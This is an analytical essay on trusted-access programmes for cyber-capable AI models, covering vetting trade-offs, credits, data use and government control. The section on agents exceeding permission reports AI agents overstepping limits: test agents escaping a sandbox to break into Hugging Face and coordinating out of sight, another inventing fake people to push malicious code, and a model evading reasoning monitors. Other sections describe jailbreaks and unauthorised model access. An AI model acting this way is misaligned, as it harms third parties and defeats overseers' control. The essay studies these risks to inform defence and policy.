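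Developers could measure the effect of access without denying it to anyone for long. Anthropic has more applicants for Red Team Access than it can process on time. If it chose at random which qualified applicants to admit first, it could compare them after a few months with those still waiting, by how many flaws each group had repaired and how quickly each had contained attacks.

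## How access controls can fail

OpenAI and Anthropic built their access programmes to limit their models' most dangerous abilities to people who will use them responsibly. An attacker can get around this by gaining access to a restricted model, tricking the public version of a model into helping, or using a different model. The programmes can also fail without an attacker, when a legitimate user's agent breaks into a system the user had no permission to test. Stricter vetting keeps out some attackers but does not prevent this second kind of failure.

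### Unauthorised users

The clearest case of outsiders using a restricted cyber model involves Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum gained access to it in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, and kept using it. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the story, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

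The group didn't need much skill. Fortune (2026) reports that one member was a contractor for Anthropic, and that the group guessed where the model was by using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the techniques as ordinary and well known, and advises closer scrutiny of AI vendors.

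Nobody in the group had to pass vetting, so stricter vetting of Glasswing's partners would not have kept them out. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* criticises relying on vendors' environments instead of technical controls. One such control would be to check on every request that the account is approved for that model, which would probably have stopped the group even after it guessed the right address.

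The group reportedly did no cyber work with Mythos Preview, which limited the harm but also made the group harder to catch. Monitoring designed to detect attacks won't flag an intruder who asks for help with a website. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

There is less public evidence about impostors who pass the vetting itself. GTG-1002's operators pretended to be defensive testers in conversation with Claude, not in an application for trusted access. Someone with a fake testing firm may still have been approved and gone unnoticed, because a successful impostor would look like any other customer.

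In the autumn, the NCSC found attackers using model access from illegal resellers, though the accounts were probably mostly ordinary ones, which are much easier to get than vetted ones. A hardware key doesn't stop a dishonest user from logging in and submitting other people's requests for a fee. It also doesn't stop an insider at a trusted organisation, who already has the key, the approved computer and a plausible reason for asking.

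The risk grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each approved user has a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of selling access or losing control of an account. An organisation with 25 users, Anthropic's limit for Specialized Access, would have about a 0.5 percent chance of a breach each year. Across 200 such organisations, the chance of at least one breach in a given year would be about 63 percent. The 1 in 5,000 figure is invented, but the example illustrates why a developer should plan for a breach even if every customer is careful.

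A few misused accounts may be tolerable if a model is only slightly better than public ones. For the strongest models, it would help to limit how much work one account can do in a day and to investigate sudden changes in a user's behaviour. For example, if a malware analyst starts attacking banks' payment systems at three in the morning, the provider should call the analyst, even if the login is genuine.

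### Defeated safeguards

Most attackers will never apply for trusted access, but they can try to jailbreak the public version of a model. Digital Today reports that testers found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in about six hours and then got dangerous answers to every malicious request they had prepared.

Jailbreaks vary a lot in how much they help an attacker, and developers and governments have had no agreed way to compare them. This mattered in June 2026, when a US Commerce Department order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 over a finding that critics considered minor. When Anthropic made the model available again, it published a draft scale that uses four scores to grade the severity of cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below.

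| Score | What it measures | Lowest when | Highest when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have | It adds nothing to existing tools | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | The user needs a lot of skill with AI models | The model does most of the work |
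| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain it | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it confidential | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak rates CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Anthropic can raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but cannot lower it.

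Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before its disclosure would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would give attackers no advantage and would rate CJS-0.

Measuring the gain over existing tools is sensible, but the result depends heavily on which tools are used for comparison. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, both with safeguards, and somebody jailbreaks both on the same day. If each company counts the other's model as a tool that attackers already have, both jailbreaks could be rated CJS-0, even though attackers had neither jailbroken model the day before. Anthropic's draft doesn't settle whether a rival's model should be counted with or without its safeguards. The discoverability score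 can also suddenly become outdated if a confidential jailbreak leaks.

A jailbreak is also not enough for a successful attack. GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one answer. But a long intrusion needs many answers, some of them will be wrong, and each blocked attempt gives OpenAI a reason to look at the account.

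Developers can make jailbreaks less useful by finding and fixing them early. Anthropic invites outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and OpenAI retests its models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Anthropic also gave Fable 5's safeguard classifiers a wider "safety margin" than those of previous models, so they block some harmless requests to let fewer dangerous ones through.

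A wide margin is easier to justify if defenders have another way to do their work. Anthropic blocks the use of Fable 5 for exploit development and simulated attacks until it can better limit these uses to "known good actors", which is the purpose of a trusted access programme.

### Attackers who use other models

An attacker can also switch models after a refusal. The budget models in BypassGym are good enough for basic antivirus evasion, and the most successful of them came from DeepSeek, which also releases open-weight models.

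Newer models have also gained less at evasion than at other skills. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra averaged 52 percent on evasion exercises and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51 percent. Sol had scored 56 percent in Irregular's July tests, so a difference of a few points means little. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Astra scored 100 percent and Sol 85 percent.

Anthropic lists evasion, along with ransomware, among the prohibited uses that Fable 5's classifiers should always block. It acknowledges that defenders also do this work regularly, but considers it much more useful to attackers. On Anthropic's severity scale, though, a jailbreak would rate at or near CJS-0 if it helped only with evasion, and no more than a budget model could.

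Developers still have reasons to stop leading models from helping attackers evade defences. A leading model might be much better at this than a downloaded one during a live intrusion, which BypassGym did not test. Blocking this one step also forces an attacker to divide the work between models, which takes time and skill. But once an attacker moves to a downloaded model, the developer can no longer see what they are doing.

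Restrictions make more sense for some abilities than for others.

| Ability | Who has it | What restricting leading models can do |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising known malware from common security products | Budget models | Very little |
| Breaking in through old weaknesses such as default passwords | Agent frameworks running on cheap open models | Very little |
| Completing a long attack on a weakly defended simulated network | Leading models often; the open-weight Kimi K3 once in ten attempts | Delay reliable use for a while |
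| Taking over a well-configured simulated network when nobody responds | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Delay it, probably by months |
| Finding new flaws in well-protected software and building exploits for them | The most capable models, such as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber | Delay it, probably by months |

The fourth row refers to Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test network. AISI has not yet published results on that network for models from companies other than OpenAI, so the ability may be less rare than it appears from the table.

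How long the delay would last is uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so AISI's estimate of a four- to seven-month gap would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. But AISI warns against using the estimate to predict big jumps, and that warning probably applies to Astra too.

Stronger defences help whichever model the attacker uses. Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", and Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past such targets in OpenAI's own tests. That standard is demanding, since Astra did break into a browser and an operating system that OpenAI described as hardened, and most organisations are far from meeting it.

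### Agents that exceed their permission

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full abilities. The agents were supposed to solve the exercises, but many looked for the answers instead. Starting on 8 July, they used a flaw in an internal software service to reach the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, they obtained production credentials and four private code repositories.

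An investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board. Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

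OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network scanning, and staff traced it to the agents but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the internal service. They shut the service down, fixed the known flaws and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. The agents got out the next day through a different flaw.

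OpenAI argues that customers don't use its models this way. When it repeated the exercises with the software and standing instructions that it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. Its automatic review system would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Both findings are more reassuring for ChatGPT users than for a Daybreak customer that builds its own agent through the API, with its own instructions and reduced safeguards.

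In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the outside investigators warn that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. METR's Ajeya Cotra told Axios that the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers.

Other testers had similar trouble in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

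An estimated one in five of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds, compared with one of the 35 with Sol. But the runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts and files that others had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agents think there was no permitted solution. AISI did not find that the mistake fully explained their behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions.

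In a separate test by Irregular, a model mistakenly attacked a real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. OpenAI (2026) explains that the exercise's fictional target happened to have the same name as the real site, and that a configuration error had connected the testing environment to the internet when it was supposed to be offline.

Identity checks would not have prevented any of these incidents. The users were an AI developer, a government institute and a professional testing firm, all of which would pass any reasonable vetting. A hardware key can confirm that the right person started the work, but an agent may then run for hours and take thousands of actions that the person never sees.

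OpenAI has tried to deal with this in training. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber lapsed in about one run in 1,400 when tested on a hard task surrounded by other services that were deliberately easy to break into. Those runs left out OpenAI's usual safety instructions. OpenAI observed no violations when the instructions were included.

Even at a rate of one in 1,400, a company that ran 10,000 such tasks could expect about seven violations. Observing none wouldn't mean the true rate is zero. If OpenAI had done 3,000 runs without a violation, a rate of one in 1,000 would still be plausible. The test also resembles the Hugging Face incident, so it is a better guide to whether OpenAI fixed that problem than to how the model would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

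Irregular compared GPT-6 Cyber's skills with those of GPT-6 Astra, the model it is based on, but the comparison did not test whether GPT-6 Cyber stays in scope. The closest outside evidence on that is about Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, made unsanctioned attacks in simulated cyber evaluations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

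OpenAI had found the opposite in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results could be right, since a model may behave well in ordinary programming and still go too far when asked to hack something. AISI's test is more relevant to Daybreak customers, who mostly want the model for security work. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber further, so it may do better than Astra, but an outside group should repeat AISI's test on it.

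Monitoring by the developer can catch some of what training misses, but Campus Technology reports that Astra could sometimes evade monitors of its reasoning when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI has not found that Astra does this unprompted in normal use, but a customer would be unwise to rely on those monitors alone.

### Controls inside the user's organisation

A hospital can identify its own servers more easily than OpenAI can, so it is in a much better position to enforce the limits of a test. Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that a customer is not ready to use cyber AI just because a vendor has admitted it.

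The most useful control is probably a network that cannot carry the agent's traffic to any system outside the test. If the hospital wants to check a repair, it can give the agent a copy of the server on a separate network, with no patient data and no route to the internet. An agent that misunderstands its instructions then has nothing else to attack. OpenAI requires approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber, but these limit where requests to the model can come from, not which systems the agent can reach.

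Some work needs wider access, for example to download tools. OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that existed for that purpose, so the hospital should treat such a service as a possible way out. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security goal, so that one unknown flaw can't defeat them all. AISI has decided that its staff must justify internet access for each evaluation, rather than grant it by default as before.

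The hospital also needs to write down what the agent may do, including what seems obvious. AISI had listed the networks its agents could attack and several they could not, but had not explained how they could use the open internet. It helps to check that the task is possible, and to tell the agent to stop and report if it can't finish by permitted means. Agents in both the OpenAI and AISI incidents had faced tasks that were, or appeared to be, impossible.

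*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* (Jungco) recommends giving each agent the fewest permissions it needs, keeping logs that it can't alter, and requiring human approval for code changes and messages to outsiders. Requiring approval for every action would be impractical. One attacker's agent this autumn ran about 800 commands in 140 minutes, and reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take a person almost seven hours. It makes more sense to require approval for a few kinds of action, such as using a new password or connecting to a live server.

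Someone must also be ready to stop the agent. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, and its staff correctly traced it to the agents but let the test continue. A hospital could avoid that mistake with a standing rule to stop the agent immediately at any sign of activity outside the test network, and to keep it off until someone has explained what happened.

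## Who is admitted, who pays and who decides

A hospital can test its servers with a less restricted model only after a developer has admitted the hospital to a programme. Any vetting process mistakenly admits some attackers and turns away some defenders. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. If a check rejects 90 percent of the malicious applicants and 5 percent of the honest ones, it admits 10 attackers and excludes 495 defenders.

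Honest applicants outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1, so about 85 percent of the people this check rejects are honest, even though it rejects a much larger share of malicious applicants than of honest ones. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that somebody is dangerous.

The developer can be stricter by requiring a higher score on the same evidence. How many more honest applicants this rejects depends on how closely honest and malicious applications resemble each other. The table assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with the distance between them set to match the figures above.

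| Malicious applicants rejected | Attackers admitted | Defenders excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25 | 120 |
| 90% | 10 | 495 |
| 95% | 5 | 990 |
| 99% | 1 | 2,715 |

Reducing the number of attackers admitted from 25 to 10 excludes 25 more defenders for each attacker kept out. Going from 10 to 5 excludes 99 more for each, and going from 5 to 1 excludes 431 more. Whether that last step is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the model is. Better evidence about applicants would mean fewer attackers admitted and fewer defenders excluded, but someone has to produce that evidence and someone has to check it.

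OpenAI says in its application form for organisations that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and it relies on its other safeguards to limit the damage. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts, apologised for what it called its own error, and invited the owners to reapply without guaranteeing approval. It did not describe the fault. If the process had been approving people without a proper check, the correction also removed access from honest users.

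### Defenders who are likely to be left out

In the example, the 495 excluded defenders are a random sample of the honest applicants. Real vetting is more likely to keep turning away the same sorts of people, those who can't easily prove what they do. OpenAI's principle, set out in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), is that access should reach defenders broadly but "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". A small hospital may rank low on trust only because nobody has had a reason to assess it.

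OpenAI considers, among other factors, "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This favours large software companies like Microsoft. A volunteer who maintains an obscure library that thousands of products depend on might deserve an equally high rating, but would get it only from a reviewer who knows the library.

Independent researchers can have trouble even with the lower tier. In an undated thread on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes applying as an individual to do research outside work. The identity check succeeded, but OpenAI's system still responded that it couldn't verify the researcher or that the account was ineligible. Four or five more attempts ended the same way. Anthropic had approved the same person at once, and OpenAI had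 approved a colleague on the same team after a few tries. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals.

The researcher suspected a software bug, which is plausible, since the message was to try again. OpenAI may also have had a reason it didn't disclose. Neither the researcher nor an outsider can tell which, so the researcher doesn't know what to fix.

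OpenAI now lets applicants try again if the verification page offers another attempt, but support staff still can't overrule a denial or describe the checks behind it. A second attempt doesn't require anyone to review the case or consider new evidence, as an appeal would. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after a week.

Volunteer maintainers face smaller obstacles that add up. They need a paid plan and a hardware key, which they must keep safe. Someone who loses every way of logging in must use a saved recovery key and then wait 48 hours, which is a long time during an intrusion. Someone who has also lost the recovery key may never get the account back. Locking out one analyst for two days would hardly affect a company with ten approved analysts, but many open-source projects have only one maintainer.

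Hospitals and utilities often lack the budget, staff and time for cyber defence (Axios, *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*, 2026). An administrator has to submit the organisation's application and describe its security abilities. An employee usually can't apply alone from a work account instead, because OpenAI requires individuals to use an account protection that isn't available on employer-managed accounts. Many of these organisations will never apply, so a programme could approve 99 percent of its applicants and still miss most of the hospitals that need it.

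Location excludes other defenders completely. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI says only that it may add more. Its expansions so far have mostly followed American alliances. On 23 September 2026, OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government for defending civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team had handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals and power companies. Hospitals in countries on poor terms with the United States also get attacked, but a developer has good reason to worry that their governments would take over any access it gave them. These hospitals still benefit when others repair software they use. For their own systems, they will probably rely on open-weight models.

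### Who pays, and OpenAI's $1 billion

In April 2026 OpenAI offered defenders $10 million in credits, according to Tarre's *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* (2026). On 3 September it raised the sum to $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The larger commitment is to organisations with few resources, beginning in the United States. Water and electricity companies, state and local governments, small banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers get priority. OpenAI intended to include partner countries within weeks.

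These are mostly the defenders whom vetting and cost would otherwise exclude, so OpenAI has chosen its targets well. It is harder to judge how much help they will get, because OpenAI describes the $1 billion in one place as subsidised access and in another as access plus training, technical support and partnerships, and does not say how much goes to each. Credits also cost a company less than their face value, since the list price normally includes a profit margin.

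If 20,000 organisations shared the money equally, each would receive $50,000 in credits. OpenAI's Linux project cost about $1,280 per flaw, so at that rate the credits would cover finding, exploiting and patching about 39 flaws. That could be very useful to a software project. A water company whose main weakness is a default password needs an employee with a free afternoon to change it, and the credits don't cover wages, so the training may matter more there. OpenAI has started a pilot with MS-ISAC, a body that shares threat information and helps with incidents at thousands of American public organisations. An initial group will get hands-on help deciding which findings to fix first.

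OpenAI wants defenders to use the $1 billion in credits within six months, or about $5.5 million a day. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval when it made the announcement. To meet the target, OpenAI must either admit many small organisations quickly, which conflicts with careful vetting, or let a few large users consume most of the credits. The application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, does not guarantee applicants funding or access to a model.

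Early signs of demand reveal little. Utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia, which together serve more than half of the US population, attended a meeting that OpenAI held that week. As Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out, that figure counts utilities that attended, not those that use the models.

A week later, OpenAI offered every verified federal, state, local or tribal government body in the United States Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price, under an agreement that runs until the end of 2028 (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). A town's water department will find a 27-month discount much easier to plan around than credits that OpenAI wants spent by March. Government bodies must still request Daybreak Red separately and pay full price for it.

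### Monitoring and confidentiality

In late October 2026 OpenAI emailed Daybreak Blue members to say that from 29 November it would use Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even for people who had switched off the setting that allows this. Personal-account users had all been excluded from the training data by default, because OpenAI requires them to turn on extra account security, which switches the setting off automatically. *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that business and enterprise accounts were exempt.

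Security researchers were angry, and Johnson reports that some feared OpenAI would use their work to train models that compete with their businesses. The other problem was confidentiality, because a Blue user may be discussing an unpatched flaw in the system of a client they have promised secrecy. The user can't control what happens to the details once they are in a training set. Cornelißen advised readers to keep such material out of their sessions until they could opt out, which would have ruled out much of the work that Blue is meant for.

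OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, then told Johnson that customers could continue to keep their Daybreak sessions out of model training, and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse. The original notice was broader. According to Johnson, it said OpenAI would use the data "to improve our models, including to help strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse", and "including" implies other purposes as well. OpenAI may have drafted the notice badly or changed its mind. Either way, its customers were right to object, because they could only go by what the notice said.

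Even under the clarified policy, OpenAI can use interactions that its safety checks flag. This is much less risky than general training, because a general model trained on a conversation about an unpublished flaw might help a stranger find it, whereas a safeguard classifier trained on the same conversation only outputs whether to block something. But the flagged sessions will tend to be the most sensitive, since an analyst's description of a serious unrepaired flaw looks a lot like an attacker's.

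How the dispute affected people also depended on the contract they could get. A bank with an enterprise account was never at risk, while an independent researcher had to wait for an opt-out. Cornelißen suggests that teams move their work to a business account, which is sensible for a company but doesn't help people who can't get such an account.

Some customers require that a developer keep none of their data. A hospital may need this for patients' records, and a law firm for its clients' files. But a developer that keeps no data can't look back for patterns of misuse. OpenAI handles exemptions from data retention separately from Daybreak approval and adds a safety requirement for GPT-6 Cyber.

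Anthropic seems to have relaxed its position on admitting organisations with zero data retention. Its undated form, *Cyber Use Case*, states that they aren't currently eligible for the Cyber Verification Program, but the rules it published in October 2026 provide for participants with an exemption, so the form is probably older. A complete ban would exclude some of the most careful defenders, while an unconditional exemption would be useful to an impostor. It seems reasonable to allow the exemption only for customers who have passed stricter checks and agree to keep their own logs for an investigation. The developer would then depend on customers to hand over honest logs, which dishonest customers won't do.

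### What governments can get and what they can stop

Private companies had access to Mythos Preview before CISA, the American agency that defends civilian government networks. CISA got full access around 10 June 2026 and still lacked clear guidance from the White House a week later, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The Commerce Department's export order of 12 June cut defenders off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had restored access by 1 July. Defenders had done nothing to cause the interruption and could not appeal against it. Vetting by Anthropic could not have protected them, because the government objected to the model itself.

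OpenAI came under milder pressure that summer, when it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes both episodes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) and considers the result a licensing system in practice.

An executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects US government systems, has a key role in testing the models. Its deputy director would not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In early November The Information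 reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

As of December 2026, developers write the admission rules for their own programmes. The government can ask to test a model first, and can use export controls against a model it objects to. A developer can legally decline the request, but after June it would have to consider whether an order might follow. The 30 days also affect defenders. If a company delays a release until testing ends, hospitals wait too, though the delay harms them less if attackers have no comparable model.

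Some governments have been given access ahead of other users. In November, OpenAI gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI, and NATO staff built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with the company's help, according to *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026). At the time, most Daybreak Blue users still had the same safeguards on Astra as the public. NATO's early access is easy to justify because hostile states constantly attack the networks it protects. But armed forces and intelligence agencies also attack networks, and vetting can confirm that an applicant is a ministry of defence without confirming that it will use the model only for defence.

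OpenAI counts defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users, while Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve such customers. The public can't compare the results of the two policies without knowing which agencies have access and on what terms.

### Private companies as gatekeepers

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which defenders get their strongest models, and both also sell security products. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page promotes Codex Security, which looks for threats, writes patches and checks that they work. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans code and suggests repairs. A start-up with a competing scanner might need the same models to keep up. To get them, it would have to apply to a rival and describe its plans in the application.

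The two companies could misuse this position without refusing anyone, by delaying an approval or giving their own product a month's head start. An applicant who is denied without explanation can't tell whether the reason was safety or commercial interest. The lack of explanation that frustrated the researcher on OpenAI's forum is therefore also a competition problem.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to admit other security companies, because it earns money when they use its models. In September it announced more than 35 partner products and services built on its models, and cybersecurity companies are among Daybreak's approved users. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI is shutting out the whole industry, though it could still be stricter with the few firms that compete with it most directly. A security company that suspects OpenAI will learn from its sessions and copy its product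 may avoid the model, even if the suspicion is wrong, and its customers will then be less well protected.

The best argument for leaving the decision with developers is that they can act quickly. Anthropic's first partners were using Mythos Preview roughly two months before CISA had full access. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities access, technical help and up to $1 million in free credits, and some teams used the offer to fix flaws without interrupting the water supply. If a regulator took six months to write admission rules, a typical open-weight model would have caught up before the rules were finished. Developers also know their models best and are the first to see misuse.

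Speed is a good reason to let a developer make the first decision, though it is a much weaker reason to let the developer make the final one in private. A hospital loses little by waiting two days for approval, but if OpenAI wrongly rejects it and won't reconsider, the speed of the decision doesn't help the hospital.

### Published criteria, appeals and independent vetting

Publishing the admission criteria is the easiest reform, and Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI by listing the evidence it accepts for Red Team Access. OpenAI publishes broad factors such as risk and intended use, which give applicants little idea of what to improve. Detailed criteria also help impostors prepare, which is a serious objection to publishing how a fraud check works. The objection does not apply to a requirement for two certified testers, because an impostor who knows the rule still has to find them.

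The companies could also publish how many applicants they reject, by country, size and type of organisation, and how many approved users they later remove for misuse. Outsiders could then see whether rival security firms wait longer than others. They still couldn't fully measure how many impostors are approved, since those who are never caught don't appear in any count.

Appeals would help applicants whom the published criteria fit badly. In the example with 10,000 applicants, suppose everyone the check rejects appeals, and reviewers who look at new evidence admit 80 percent of these defenders and 10 percent of these attackers. In total, the programme would then admit 19 attackers and exclude 99 defenders. Relaxing the original check until it rejected only 75 percent of attackers would have admitted 25 attackers and still excluded 120 defenders. Appeals produce fewer errors of both kinds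 because the reviewers have evidence that the check didn't use. A company that is giving away $1 billion can afford to pay for the 585 appeals, which would take one person about seven months at two hours each.

Automatic retries are a poor substitute. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of being admitted at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, three attempts raise the chance to about 27 percent. Retries will probably also admit a defender who failed because of a random software fault, but they won't help one who lacks a certificate.

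Independent vetting would address the conflict of interest most directly, because the reviewer would have no competing product to protect. It could also save effort for researchers, who must now satisfy each developer separately and may get opposite answers. For small public bodies, an organisation like MS-ISAC would be a natural choice, because it already knows its members and could vouch for a rural hospital that has no security team to show OpenAI. The present pilot covers training and assistance and gives MS-ISAC no say over admission. Anthropic does review applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. This provides a second opinion, but the government has its own interest in who gets powerful hacking tools.

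A shared vetting body's mistakes would affect every developer's programme. An impostor who deceived it could get into all of them, and a defender it wrongly rejected would have nowhere else to apply. It would also have to work as fast as the developers do now. These problems would be smaller if each developer still made the first decision and could suspend an account as soon as it saw misuse, while the outside body heard appeals and audited a sample of decisions.
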